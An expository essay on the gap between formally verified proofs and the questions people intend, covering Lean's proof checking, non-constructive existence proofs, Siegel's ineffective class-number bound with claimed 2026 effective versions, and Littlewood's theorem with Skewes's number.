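# Formally valid answers that miss the intended mathematical question

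## What a proof checker certifies and what a question asks for

In mathematics, a formally valid answer satisfies every condition in the written question. It can still miss the intended question, because the written version may capture only part of what the asker wanted to learn. Suppose someone asks how large the whole-number solutions of an equation can be. A proof that the equation has only finitely many solutions shows that an upper limit exists, but may not show how to calculate it. Mathematicians have argued about answers like this since the late nineteenth century. The argument now also applies to proofs that programs write and other programs check, because checking confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written.

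### What the certificate covers

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematics in a language precise enough for a computer to verify each step. Lean is a widely used proof assistant, and Mathlib is its main library of formal mathematics. A person or a program first writes the question or claim in Lean's language, as a formal statement. Someone then supplies a proof, and a proof checker accepts or rejects it.

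Lean's proof checker is a small piece of software called the kernel. The much larger system around it includes an editor, flexible notation and "tactics", which are programs that produce steps of a proof. In *What is the kernel?*, ammkrn explains that the two are separate so that anyone can take a finished proof out of the larger system and verify it without trusting that system. ammkrn adds that tactics don't need to be trusted either, because they must end by producing a proof that the kernel can check. In principle, then, the kernel's check provides the same assurance whether a student or a language model wrote the proof.

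*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes a series of increasingly strict checks. In everyday work, a double check mark beside a theorem is enough. It means that the kernel has accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The next check is a command that prints the axioms the theorem depends on, which exposes any gap covered with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The strictest check is for proofs that may be malicious, and the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that group. A trusted person writes the formal statement in a separate file, and a tool named comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, checks it again, and confirms that it proves the trusted statement rather than a similar-looking one.

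Even the strictest checking relies on assumptions, several of them about the software, and events in 2026 showed that these can fail in practice. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes a fix for a bug that let malicious code get the kernel to accept a proof of a false statement, and therefore of any theorem, even under comparator. An independent checker, nanoda, did not share the bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) records that the developers tightened the kernel again less than a month later.

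Better kernels will reduce that kind of risk, but they won't address the last assumption on the manual's list, that the trusted file contains no human error and no misleading presentation of the theorem. The kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. To establish what the theorem means, a person has to read its statement and every definition it relies on.

Someone reading the formal statement may find a mistake, such as a forgotten condition that allows a case the asker never had in mind. But if the asker wanted more than the written question required, the formal statement can match the question exactly, and the reader will find no mistake.

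### What a question can ask for

Questions in mathematics ask for quite different things:

- A truth value. Is every even number above 2 the sum of two primes? The answer is yes or no.
- A value. What is the limit of 2/n as n grows?
- An object. Find a Fermat number, that is a number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1, which is not prime. Taking n = 5 works, because 4,294,967,297 = 641 × 6,700,417.
- A method. How does one find the greatest common divisor of two numbers? The answer is a procedure, such as Euclid's.
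- A bound. How large can the solutions of this equation be?
- An explanation. Why does the pattern hold? A proof that grinds through ten thousand cases can settle that it holds and explain very little.

A central notion in logicians' theory of questions, the direct answer, comes from *The logic of questions and answers* (Belnap and Steel, 1976). They describe it as an answer that "completely, but just completely, answers the question". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a direct answer need not be true. If the question asks for the smallest prime above 10, "11" and "13" are both direct answers, although "13" is wrong. "An odd number" is true but incomplete, so it is not a direct answer.

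Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) apply the notion to Lean in *Beyond Theorem Proving*. They treat a problem as a condition P with one blank. A direct answer is an expression that fills the blank and uses only what the problem introduced before it. Solving the problem means finding such an expression, â, and proving P(â). The scheme covers what logicians call whether-questions and which-questions, including yes-or-no questions and requests for a number, a set or a counterexample. It does not cover why-questions, which ask for an explanation.

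Putting a question into this form requires decisions that its wording left open. "Solve x² − 1 = 0" could mean finding one solution, such as −1, or finding all of them, {−1, 1}. Liu and colleagues call these find-one and find-all problems and write a different condition for each. A person would nearly always want both solutions, but the wording does not strictly require them.

Their most useful example is to calculate the limit of 2/n as n goes to infinity. The condition on the answer a is "a equals the limit of 2/n". Substituting the expression "the limit of 2/n" for a gives "the limit of 2/n equals the limit of 2/n", which holds because everything equals itself. The expression is therefore a valid direct answer with a one-word proof, but it is useless because anyone marking the exercise wants 0.

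An answer that restates the question is hard to rule out because "0" and "the limit of 2/n" name the same number, so a condition on the number alone can't accept one and reject the other. The asker's preference is about the form of the answer. A reader who sees 0 learns where the sequence is heading, but the limit expression only repeats the question. An instruction to simplify has the same problem, since the original expression qualifies if the answer only has to equal it.

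Liu and colleagues therefore call a direct answer â correct only if P(â) holds and answering the problem with â aligns with human intuition. The proof checker can enforce the first requirement. *FormalConjectures.Util.Answer*, part of the documentation for Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, makes the same distinction. Any proof that Lean accepts can fill a gap left for a proof, but filling a gap left for an answer requires a judgement of mathematical meaning, which the documentation assigns to human mathematicians. Circular answers, which are formally correct only because they restate the condition in the question, are a practical nuisance for anyone who gives such problems to a machine.

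### Existence with and without a witness

The gap is wider for statements of the form "there is an x such that...". A witness is an object that makes such a statement true. For example, 5 is a witness for "there is an n such that 2^(2^n) + 1 is not prime". A constructive proof supplies a witness or a method for producing one, while a non-constructive proof shows that a witness exists without giving a way to find it. A non-constructive proof may derive a contradiction from the assumption that no witness exists, or split into cases without determining which case holds.

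The same distinction applies to bounds. A bound is effective if the proof gives a way to compute it, and ineffective if it contains a constant that the proof shows to exist but gives no way to compute. For an artificial example, take Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. We can prove that there is a number C such that, if the conjecture fails anywhere, it fails at some number no larger than C. If the conjecture is true, any C will do, say 4. If it is false, let C be the smallest counterexample. Anyone who knew C could settle the conjecture by testing finitely many numbers, but the proof doesn't give C, and finding out which case applies would require settling the conjecture first.

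The standard classroom example is the question of whether there are irrational numbers a and b such that a^b is rational. A number is irrational if it can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers. Dov Jarden published the following proof in 1953. The number √2 is irrational. Let x = √2^√2, which is either rational or irrational.

- If x is rational, take a = √2 and b = √2. Both are irrational, and a^b = x is rational.
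- If x is irrational, take a = x and b = √2. Then a^b = (√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2, which is rational.

A suitable pair exists in either case, so the theorem is true. But as Computational Complexity's *What Makes a Constructive Proof?* (2023) puts it, "You just know it exists." The proof narrows the choice to two candidates without showing which one is suitable.

In Lean the formal statement could be `∃ a b : ℝ, Irrational a ∧ Irrational b ∧ ¬ Irrational (a ^ b)`. The kernel would accept Jarden's argument because Lean permits the law of excluded middle, the principle that any statement is either true or false (it follows from Lean's axiom of choice). The proof would fully answer the question of whether such numbers exist, but it would not provide the numbers to someone who had asked for them.

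Deeper number theory settles which candidate to take. In 1930 Rodion Kuzmin proved that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any non-zero polynomial with whole-number coefficients. It is therefore irrational. Its square root, √2^√2, must also be irrational, because the square of a rational number is rational. So the pair that works is a = √2^√2, b = √2. In 1934 Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider proved a general theorem that if A and B are roots of such polynomials, A is neither 0 nor 1, and B is irrational, then A^B is transcendental. Harvey Mudd College's *Rational Irrational Power* also uses this theorem to settle the matter.

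Both results are older than Jarden's note, so specialists already knew the fact that his proof handles by splitting into cases. Mathematics and Computation's *Constructive gem* (2009) sharply objects that the excluded middle looks essential only because the argument treats the rationality of x as unknown. The post then gives an explicit pair that needs no deep theorem, with a = √2 and b = 2 log₂3 = log₂9. Then a^b = 2^(½ × log₂9) = 9^½ = 3. If log₂9 equaled m/n for positive whole numbers m and n, then 2^m would equal 9^n, which is impossible because 2^m is even and 9^n is odd. So log₂9 is irrational. This proof is much shorter to verify than Kuzmin's, and it gives the asker two numbers to type into a calculator.

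By constructive standards, Jarden's argument proves a different theorem. Robert Harper stated it in a comment under the same post as the claim that it is not the case that a^b is irrational for all irrational a and b. Suppose it were. Then √2^√2 would be irrational, and so (√2^√2)^√2 would be irrational, but that number is 2. This argument needs no case split, and it needs no witness because the theorem doesn't assert that a pair exists. Harper's version and the existence statement are equivalent in classical logic. A Lean user who proved either could derive the other in a line or so, so a certificate for the existence statement doesn't show whether anyone has found a specific pair.

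A proof can also name its object and still be non-constructive in the logician's sense. Computational Complexity describes an example from the theory of computation. Kannan proved that a certain class of problems, one level above NP, contains a problem that circuits of size n² cannot solve. His proof has two cases, depending on whether circuits of that size can solve SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. If they can't, SAT is the hard problem. If they can, a theorem of Karp and Lipton implies that the class contains a harder problem, and that problem works instead. Jin-Yi Cai and Osamu Watanabe, and independently Sunny Daniels, later described one specific problem that works in both cases, but their argument that it works still uses the same two cases. This would satisfy someone who wanted a specific object but not a strict constructivist, so it is worth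 asking which sense of "constructive" a person means before giving a proof.

### The quarrel over existence

For constructivists, a proof like Jarden's is defective as a proof of existence, because they take "there is an x" to mean that one can produce an x, and "P or Q" to mean that one can say which. The Dutch mathematician L.E.J. Brouwer came to hold that proofs by contradiction do not in general establish existence, although, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* points out, his own fixed-point theorem was non-constructive. Richman (1999), in *Existence Proofs*, opens with a similar question from Wittgenstein: if a proof convinces you that an equation has a root but gives you no idea where, how do you know that you understand the claim that there is one? Errett Bishop's *Foundations of Constructive Analysis* rebuilt a large part of analysis without the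 excluded middle, in answer to the worry that so strict a standard would rule out too much mathematics. Exponentials and logarithms behave as expected there, so the pair √2 and log₂9 still works.

David Hilbert defended the classical side. He thought the law of excluded middle was indispensable, and compared taking it from mathematicians to forbidding a boxer the use of his fists. His early theorems about systems of polynomials proved that certain finite collections exist without exhibiting them, and Paul Gordan reportedly said that this was theology and not mathematics. Classical mathematicians can also point to later work that built on these theorems. In 1926 Grete Hermann turned one of them into an algorithm. She used Hilbert's existence result to prove a limit on the degrees of the polynomials involved, so they can be found by solving linear equations. On this view an existence proof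 is an advance even if it doesn't construct the object, because it shows that a search for the object is not hopeless.

Classical and constructive mathematicians disagree about less than the rhetoric suggests. Paulson (2022), in *Why are you being constructive?*, shows that the excluded middle is harmless when the claim to be proved is negative, of the form "not Q". Suppose that, given Q, both P and "not P" lead to a contradiction. If Q holds, the first contradiction shows that P is false, but "not P" also leads to a contradiction. So Q is false, and the proof never has to decide whether P is true. Irrationality is a negative claim, since it says that no fraction equals the number. The excluded middle causes trouble with positive claims that something exists, which are behind most requests for a value, an object, a method or a bound.

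## Siegel's theorem: a bound whose constant nobody can compute

Carl Friedrich Gauss posed the class number problem in his *Disquisitiones Arithmeticae* of 1801. In modern terms it asks for a complete list of the imaginary quadratic fields with a given class number. Carl Ludwig Siegel's theorem of 1935 implies that every such list is finite. But his proof relies on a constant that it gives no way to compute, so it can't be used to check whether a list is complete. Nobody found a way to compute the constant for ninety years, until several papers in October 2026 gave one using a different method.

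### Class numbers

An imaginary quadratic field consists of the numbers a + b√−n, where n is a fixed positive whole number with no repeated prime factor and a and b are fractions. Each field has its own version of the whole numbers. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this can fail in a quadratic field. With √−5, for example,

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5),

and none of the four factors splits any further. The class number h measures how badly unique factorization fails. It is 1 when factorization is unique, and it is 2 for the field of √−5.

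Number theorists label each field by its discriminant, a negative whole number −d, which is −20 for the field generated by √−5. Computing h(−d) for a single field takes finitely many steps. Gauss's method amounts to counting the triples of whole numbers (a, b, c) with b² − 4ac = −d and −a < b ≤ a ≤ c, leaving out those with a = c and b negative. For d = 20 the triples are (1, 0, 5) and (2, 2, 3), so h = 2.

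The hard part is knowing when to stop calculating. The fields with d = 3, 4, 7, 8, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163 have class number 1, and further calculation will find no tenth. Proving that none exists requires a lower bound on h(−d) that exceeds 1 for every d beyond some known value.

### The theorem in two forms

Siegel's bound comes from a function attached to each field. A real character χ modulo q assigns 1, −1 or 0 to every whole number, repeats with period q, and satisfies χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n). It is primitive if it doesn't come from a character with a smaller period. Its L-function is

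L(s,χ) = 1 + χ(2)/2^s + χ(3)/3^s + χ(4)/4^s + ...

For q = 4, the values of χ repeat the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0, so L(1,χ) is the series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ..., which equals π/4.

Siegel's theorem has two forms:

- For every ε > 0 there is a C(ε) > 0 such that L(1,χ) > C(ε)q^(−ε) for every real primitive character χ modulo q.
- For every ε > 0 there is a c(ε) > 0 such that h(−d) ≥ c(ε)d^(1/2−ε) for every imaginary quadratic field of discriminant −d.

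Dirichlet's class number formula links the class number h(−d) to L(1,χ). When d is above 4, h(−d) = √d × L(1,χ)/π, where χ is the field's character, with modulus q = d. For d = 163 the class number is 1, so L(1,χ) = π/√163, or about 0.246. A field with large d can have a small class number only if its L(1,χ) is very small. As *Condtional Bounds on Siegel Zeros* (2020) points out, the formula also gives an elementary lower bound, L(1,χ) ≥ π/√q, because h is at least 1. This bound is computable, but it doesn't help with Gauss's problem because it assumes nothing more about the class number.

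### The proof by cases

L(1,χ) is in danger of being tiny if L(s,χ) equals zero at some real number β just below 1, because the function then has little room to rise before it reaches s = 1. A zero that lies within a small constant times 1/log q of 1 is a Landau–Siegel zero. Everyone expected that there were none, since the generalized Riemann hypothesis rules them out. (This is the conjecture that all the zeros of these functions with real part between 0 and 1 have real part exactly 1/2.)

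Mathematicians had used both possibilities before Siegel. Erich Hecke showed that if there are no such zeros, class numbers grow almost as fast as √d. Max Deuring in 1933 and Hans Heilbronn in 1934 found that class numbers must also rise if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is false. Heilbronn therefore proved that h(−d) tends to infinity, as Gauss had conjectured, without knowing whether the hypothesis was true.

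Siegel's proof has the same structure and a much sharper result. Theodor Estermann's simplified version of 1948 goes roughly as follows.

1. Take two different characters, χ₁ modulo q₁ and χ₂ modulo q₂. We want a lower bound for L(1,χ₂), and χ₁ is there to help. Form the product F(s) = ζ(s)L(s,χ₁)L(s,χ₂)L(s,χ₁χ₂), where ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ... is the Riemann zeta function. If we multiply out the four series, no coefficient is negative and the first is 1.
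2. Let λ = L(1,χ₁)L(1,χ₂)L(1,χ₁χ₂). Because the coefficients are non-negative, F(s) > 1/2 − aλ(q₁q₂)^(8(1−s))/(1−s) for s between 7/8 and 1, where a is a constant that can be computed. If F is zero or negative at some such point β, then λ must be at least (1−β)(q₁q₂)^(−8(1−β))/(2a).
3. So we need a β and a χ₁ for which F(β) ≤ 0 whatever χ₂ is. Suppose first that no real primitive character has a zero between 1 − ε/16 and 1. Then let χ₁ be the character modulo 3 and β any point in that interval. There ζ(β) is negative and the other three factors are positive, so F(β) < 0. Now suppose that some character does have a zero in the interval. Let χ₁ be that character and β its zero. One factor of F(β) vanishes, so F(β) = 0.
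4. Either way λ has a lower bound. The values L(1,χ₁) and L(1,χ₁χ₂) are at most a constant times log q₁ and log(q₁q₂), so we can divide them out. Since 8(1−β) is less than ε/2, this leaves L(1,χ₂) larger than a constant times q₂^(−ε/2)/log q₂, and therefore larger than C(ε)q₂^(−ε).

In step 3, the proof stops giving a way to compute the constant. If there is no zero in the interval, we choose χ₁ and β ourselves and can calculate C(ε). If there is one, C(ε) depends on β and on the modulus q₁, and it shrinks towards zero as q₁ grows. Nobody had an example of such a zero, so nobody could put in the values, and nobody could rule one out. Even after checking every character with modulus up to 10^10, a character whose modulus has a hundred digits might still have such a zero. The constant for Goldbach's conjecture in the previous section also depended on which of two cases was true, although those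 cases were invented for the purpose.

*An attempt to prove an effective Siegel theorem* (2013) states that "there is no way to compute the constant" whose existence Siegel's proof asserts. This claim is only about Siegel's proof. Another argument might supply a constant, and people kept looking for one. *Primes in arithmetic progressions and Siegel zeroes* (2026) says that the best effective limit on how close a real zero can come to 1 was Edmund Landau's, from 1918, and that Siegel's limit was much stronger but had a constant that could not be computed.

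### Finite lists that nobody could certify

Suppose we want to find every field with class number 1. With ε = 1/4, Siegel's theorem gives c × d^(1/4) ≤ h(−d) = 1, so d is at most (1/c)^4 and the list is finite. If c were 0.1, we would need to check d up to 10,000, which would take an afternoon by hand. If c were 10^(−10), we would need to check up to 10^40, which no computer can do. The theorem doesn't rule out either value, or much smaller ones.

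Siegel's theorem proves that there are finitely many fields with class number 1, but it doesn't determine which fields they are, even though it bounds d. I think most readers of Gauss's problem would take it as a request for the lists.

Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot had proved in 1934 that at most one field of class number 1 is missing from the list of nine. They could not rule out a tenth field, for the same reason that Siegel's constant cannot be computed. One hypothetical exception would constrain all the other cases, but nothing in the argument excludes the exception itself.

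Tikao Tatuzawa proved a general, computable version of this in 1951. He showed that L(1,χ) > 0.655εq^(−ε) for ε below about 0.089 and q above e^(1/ε), with at most one exception. For ε = 0.08, the class number formula then gives h(−d) > 3 for every d above 268,337, apart from at most one field. A modest computation below 268,337 therefore completes the lists for class numbers 1, 2 and 3, except that one field may be missing from the three lists combined.

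Peter Weinberger used Tatuzawa's bound for a related problem, finding the fields whose class group has exponent 2. The ideal classes form a group with h members, and exponent 2 means that every member combined with itself gives the identity. *Imaginary quadratic number fields with class groups of small exponent* (2018) reports that his list is complete if there are no Siegel zeros, and that without this assumption it is missing at most one field. This is much more informative than "finitely many", but it doesn't prove that the list is complete.

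### How others completed the lists

The problems for small class numbers were eventually solved by other methods, not by repairing Siegel's proof. In 1952 Kurt Heegner published a proof, using modular functions, that the list for class number 1 has nine members. Mathematicians didn't accept it at the time, mainly because he quoted a part of Heinrich Weber's work that they knew to be wrong, although his proof didn't use the wrong result. In 1966 Alan Baker obtained the same list from his lower bounds for combinations of logarithms. Harold Stark published another proof in 1967 and later showed that the gap in Heegner's was minor.

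Dorian Goldfeld took the key step for larger class numbers in 1976. He showed that an elliptic curve would give an effective lower bound if its L-function had a zero of order at least three at the centre of its range. This replaced Siegel's hypothetical zero with one that people might be able to exhibit. Benedict Gross and Don Zagier proved in 1986 that such a curve exists.

Joseph Oesterlé made the bound explicit. When d is prime it reads

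h(−d) > (log d)/7000,

and for other d an extra factor, which depends on the primes dividing d, makes it smaller. This is dramatically weaker than Siegel's bound. Class numbers really grow at about the rate of √d, and log d hardly grows at all. For d = 1,062,350,083 the true class number is 1978, and Oesterlé's formula guarantees at most 0.003. But 7000 is a number. If h(−d) = 1 and d is prime, then d is below e^7000, which is about 10^3040.

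No computer can search that far, so the bound alone doesn't give a complete list. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (Kimura, 2026) recounts how Mark Watkins found every field with class number up to 100 in 2004. He combined Oesterlé's bound with information about zeros of L-functions close to the real axis and a long computation. There are 42,272 such fields, and the largest d is 2,383,747. His result came 69 years after the proof that all the lists are finite. Kimura knew of no unconditional list that went further before October 2026.

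### Three primes

Some proofs that rely on Siegel's theorem also yield bounds that can't be computed. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. His proof requires primes to be spread evenly among the possible remainders on division by q, for many values of q at once. Siegel's theorem guarantees this through a corollary by Arnold Walfisz, but with an error term whose constant can't be computed. In that form, Vinogradov's theorem leaves only finitely many odd numbers to check but doesn't provide a point at which checking can stop.

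Here a proof can avoid Siegel's theorem by using a theorem of Page. In the form stated by Banks (2026) in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*, Page's theorem is that at most one primitive real character with modulus up to Q has a zero between 1 − c/log Q and 1, where c is a computable absolute constant. The proof can therefore treat this possible exception separately, using a weaker but explicit bound for its zero, although this makes the threshold larger.

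In 1956 Vinogradov's student Konstantin Borozdkin gave the threshold e^(e^16.038), which has 4,008,660 digits. This showed that Vinogradov's theorem could be made effective, but the threshold was useless in practice because nobody can check all the odd numbers below it. By 2002 Ming-Chit Liu and Tianze Wang had lowered it to e^3100, which has 1,347 digits and is still far too large for such a check.

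In 2013, Harald Helfgott proved the statement for all odd numbers above 10^27, using David Platt's computations on the zeros of finitely many L-functions. Helfgott and Platt had already checked the odd numbers up to 8.875 × 10^30 by computer, so every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. This includes numbers such as 10^50 + 1, which neither Vinogradov's nor Borozdkin's result could settle.

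### Why people kept using it

The missing constant matters much less for questions about long-run behavior. Siegel's theorem implies that log h(−d) divided by log d tends to 1/2, which gives a good approximation of how fast class numbers grow. Goldfeld's effective bound is far too weak to show this. Siegel's theorem is also used to prove the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, which shows that primes are evenly spread among remainders modulo q, on average over q. Number theorists often use this result in place of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard's proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other depends on the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem.

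In work like this, an unknown constant affects only the point from which a statement holds, and often nobody needs to know that point. Number theorists treat other ineffective results the same way, such as Klaus Roth's theorem on approximating algebraic numbers by fractions and the original form of John Littlewood's theorem on the sign changes of π(x) − li(x), the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x.

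Siegel's proof also had some value in showing exactly why the constant could not be computed. It traced the problem to one possible kind of zero, so ruling out such zeros would improve hundreds of theorems at once.

### October 2026

Yitang Zhang claimed a large part of this in the preprint *Discrete mean estimates and the Landau-Siegel zero* (2022), which asserts an effective bound of the form L(1,χ) > c/(log q)^2022. Any fixed power of log q is eventually smaller than q^ε, so even with this large exponent, the bound would make Siegel's theorem effective if c were known. The preprint did not win general acceptance, and neither Banks nor Kimura relies on it in 2026.

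An OpenAI manuscript dated 1 October 2026, which an internal model produced, goes further. It claims that there is an absolute constant c > 0 such that (1−β) log q ≥ c for every real zero β between 0 and 1 of every primitive real character. In other words, Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. Banks describes the proof as short and terse. His outline of it runs like this:

1. Suppose that χ has a real zero extremely close to 1. Then χ(p) = −1 for most primes p, over a range that extends to a large power of q. This is a classical fact, and the zero plays no further part.
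2. Take numbers of the form n₁ + n₂√m + n₃√2 + n₄√(2m), where √m generates the quadratic field of χ and each nᵢ runs from 0 to N − 1. Build a square table whose entries are products of powers of these numbers and their conjugates, meaning the same numbers with the signs of some square roots flipped. With the right choice of rows, the determinant of the table is not zero. Multiplying it by its own conjugates gives a non-zero whole number.
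3. The entries are not too large, so neither is that whole number.
4. If χ(p) = −1, then raising one of the numbers to the power p gives one of its conjugates, up to a multiple of p. This congruence makes the determinant divisible by a high power of p, for every such prime at once.
5. A non-zero whole number can't be smaller than something that divides it. If nearly all primes had χ(p) = −1, the divisor would be too big. So the zero can't be that close to 1.

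The argument treats each character separately, so it never uses a hypothetical zero of one character's L-function to control the others. Siegel's proof does, which is why it gives no way to compute his constant.

Even so, the OpenAI manuscript yields no numerical value for c or any other constant because, as Banks explains, it argues by contradiction along a sequence of characters. The result therefore still could not be used to finish Gauss's lists, but this time the repair took days. Banks rearranged the argument as a direct proof and obtained (1−β) log q ≥ 0.003 for q ≥ 10^10. He then used a computation by Lu, Zaman and Zhao to extend the bound to every q ≥ 3. Kerr's *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026) replaces the determinant with a pigeonhole argument and leaves the constant unspecified. Guo's *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026)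 uses elementary methods to obtain the constant 1/100 for every q.

These are all recent preprints. Banks writes that he verified every line of his version but still calls independent scrutiny essential. Kimura's Lean proof of an explicit version is probably the strongest evidence that the result is right. His constant is smaller, 0.0005811 for all q ≥ 3, rising to 0.005965 for q above about 1.61 × 10^15.

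A gap like this makes Siegel's constant computable. Hecke's theorem converts it into a lower bound for L(1,χ), and Kimura's version gives L(1,χ) ≥ 0.0058/log q for q above 1.61 × 10^15. Since log q is at most q^ε/(eε), L(1,χ) ≥ 0.0157εq^(−ε). So C(ε) = 0.0157ε works for all but finitely many characters, and one can calculate L(1,χ) for each of the rest, lowering C(ε) if necessary. The new bound is also stronger than Siegel's, because 1/log q shrinks more slowly than any q^(−ε).

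OpenAI released stronger claims in the same month, including that no Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part above 7/8. If that is true, the awkward case in Siegel's proof never occurs for ε up to 2, and his argument, unchanged, produces a computable constant. Kimura has not checked these claims and does not use them.

### Gauss's lists up to 2000

Kimura used the new bound to make the kind of complete list Gauss had asked for. Every field with class number at most 2000 has d below 1.61 × 10^15, so the search can stop there. Watkins's sieve shows that no field with d between about 1.61 × 10^9 and 1.65 × 10^15 qualifies. For smaller d, Kimura took the class numbers from tables that Mosunov and Jacobson had computed without assuming any unproved hypothesis. The final list has 16,453,493 fields, and the largest d on it is 1,062,350,083.

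The three parts have not been checked equally well. Lean's kernel and nanoda, the independent checker, both accepted the proof of the bound on d. Kimura tested the sieve program against known data, but nobody has formally verified it. The tables are other people's work, and he recomputed only part of them. His list agrees with earlier ones by Cremona and Sutherland and by Garcia and colleagues, which assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Platt and Trudgian also found the same number of fields when they counted up to d = 10^10 without using the tables. I would be surprised if the list turned out to be wrong.

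Kimura directed the project, but Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the explicit form of the argument and wrote the Lean files and the sieve program. Kimura argues that readers don't need to trust Claude for the bound, because Lean's kernel checks the proof.

The theorems that Kimura proved in Lean don't include Siegel's theorem in its classical form, and his files don't follow Siegel's proof. A formal version of the classical statement would say that for every ε > 0 there exists a C > 0 with the required property. Lean's kernel would accept Siegel's two cases, just as it would accept Jarden's. In Kimura's statements the numbers are written out, and the central one for class numbers amounts to this:

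`350131/10000 ≤ log |discr K| → 2000 < classNumber K`

The kernel can't accept this without a proof that works for exactly these values. To test this, Kimura changed the constant for the zeros from 0.0005811 to 0.0005812 in the trusted file, and comparator rejected the proof. OpenAI's final theorem in Lean leaves the constant unspecified, so Kimura could not use it. Instead, he built his bound from the explicit inequalities that OpenAI had proved as steps toward that theorem.

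## Littlewood's theorem and Skewes's number: a bound recovered from a proof that gave none

In 1914 John Littlewood proved that a standard estimate of the number of primes, which had been too high in every case anyone had checked, is sometimes too low. His proof has two cases, like Siegel's, and nobody knows which is true, so he could not give a limit on how far one must go to find an example. Other mathematicians found a limit within 41 years, and the logician Georg Kreisel argued that Littlewood's own proof already contained one. Kreisel's methods for getting such information out of proofs are still used, and they work for some kinds of theorem but provably fail for others.

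### Counting primes and estimating the count

π(x) is the number of primes up to x, so π(10) = 4. The logarithmic integral li(x) is the area under the curve 1/log t from 0 to x, with a standard convention for the point t = 1, where the curve goes off to infinity. It's a good estimate of π(x) because roughly one in every log t numbers near t is prime. When x is a million, π(x) is 78,498 and li(x) is about 130 higher. When x is ten billion, π(x) is 455,052,511 and li(x) is about 3,104 higher.

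Gauss found that li(x) was larger than π(x) for every x up to 3,000,000. *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x)* (Revers, 2025) reports that computations have found no exception up to 10^19.

Riemann found that li(x) actually estimates a slightly different count from π(x), in which the square of a prime counts as half a prime, the cube as a third, and so on. The squares add about √x/log x to that count, so li(x) should exceed π(x) by roughly this much. At ten billion the formula gives 4,343, which is the right order of magnitude.

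The rest of the difference comes from the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, so that all the relevant zeros have real part exactly 1/2, and we write u for log x, then

(π(x) − li(x)) × log x/√x ≈ −1 − 2 × (sin(γ₁u)/γ₁ + sin(γ₂u)/γ₂ + ...),

where γ₁ ≈ 14.13, γ₂ ≈ 21.02 and so on are the heights of the zeros. The −1 is the steady excess of li(x), and each zero adds a wave. For π(x) to overtake li(x), the waves have to add up to more than 1 at the same moment. They are small, and even if the 20 largest all peaked together they would only reach 0.98.

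### Littlewood's two cases

Littlewood proved that the waves add up infinitely often. He showed that, for some positive constant c, the difference π(x) − li(x) goes above c√x × log log log x/log x for arbitrarily large x, and below minus that amount for other arbitrarily large x. A modern version of the argument goes roughly like this.

1. Suppose the Riemann hypothesis is true. Take the first N waves. By a pigeonhole argument there is some u, at most exponentially large in N, at which all N waves are almost back where they were at u = 0. Just before that point the slower waves all push π(x) upwards at once. Their combined push grows like log N, because the sum 1/γ₁ + 1/γ₂ + ... has no finite limit, so with enough waves it exceeds 1. Since x = e^u, N can be as small as about log log x, which explains the triple logarithm.
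2. Suppose the hypothesis is false. Then some zero has real part β greater than 1/2, and its wave grows like x^(β−1/2) in the units used above. Eventually it swamps the −1 and swings the difference both ways. Erhard Schmidt had already dealt with this case in 1903.

We can calculate how large u needs to be in case 1, but in case 2 the answer depends on the zero that violates the hypothesis. If its real part exceeded 1/2 by only 10^(−100), its wave would hardly grow until log x was around 10^100, and nobody could rule out a zero even closer to the line. Chao and Plymen, in *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)*, therefore write that Littlewood's method gave no definite number "even in principle".

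### From Skewes to 10^316

Stanley Skewes, Littlewood's student, worked out case 1 in 1933. He showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, π(x) overtakes li(x) somewhere below e^(e^(e^79)), or about 10^(10^(10^34)), as *Fun With Very Large Numbers* (2011) recounts. Writing down how many digits this number has would take about 10^34 digits.

In 1955 Skewes removed the assumption, but the bound rose to nearly 10^(10^(10^964)). He split the cases instead by whether all the zeros up to a certain height lie within a certain tiny distance of the line. If they do, the argument for case 1 still works, because it uses only those zeros and still holds with small errors. If they don't, there is a zero below a known height and at least a known distance from the line, so he could calculate where its wave must take over. Each case now gives a number, and the larger number is a bound whichever case is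 true.

Sherman Lehman removed the split in 1966. He averaged the difference over a short range of u, with bell-curve weights. If the average is positive, π(x) exceeds li(x) somewhere in the range. Averaging flattens fast waves much more than slow ones, so he needed the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros up to height 170,000, which a computer can check. Zeros above that height could lie off the line and make their waves larger by a factor of up to e^1342 at the point he chose, but the averaging shrinks those waves by a factor of at least e^1445. If we put his values into Revers's error formula, the zeros above 170,000 contribute less than 10^(−38) in total.

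Lehman's bound was 1.65 × 10^1165. Later work mostly applied his method with more zeros of the zeta function. Te Riele (1987), in *On the sign of the difference π(x)*, lowered the bound by nearly 800 powers of ten. Carter Bays and Richard Hudson lowered it by another 54, and it has changed little since.

| Result | π(x) overtakes li(x) by about | Zeros used |
|---|---|---|
| Skewes, 1933 | 10^(10^(10^34)), if the Riemann hypothesis is true | |
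| Skewes, 1955 | 10^(10^(10^964)) | |
| Lehman, 1966 | 1.65 × 10^1165 | 12,500 |
| te Riele, 1987 | 6.69 × 10^370 | 50,000 |
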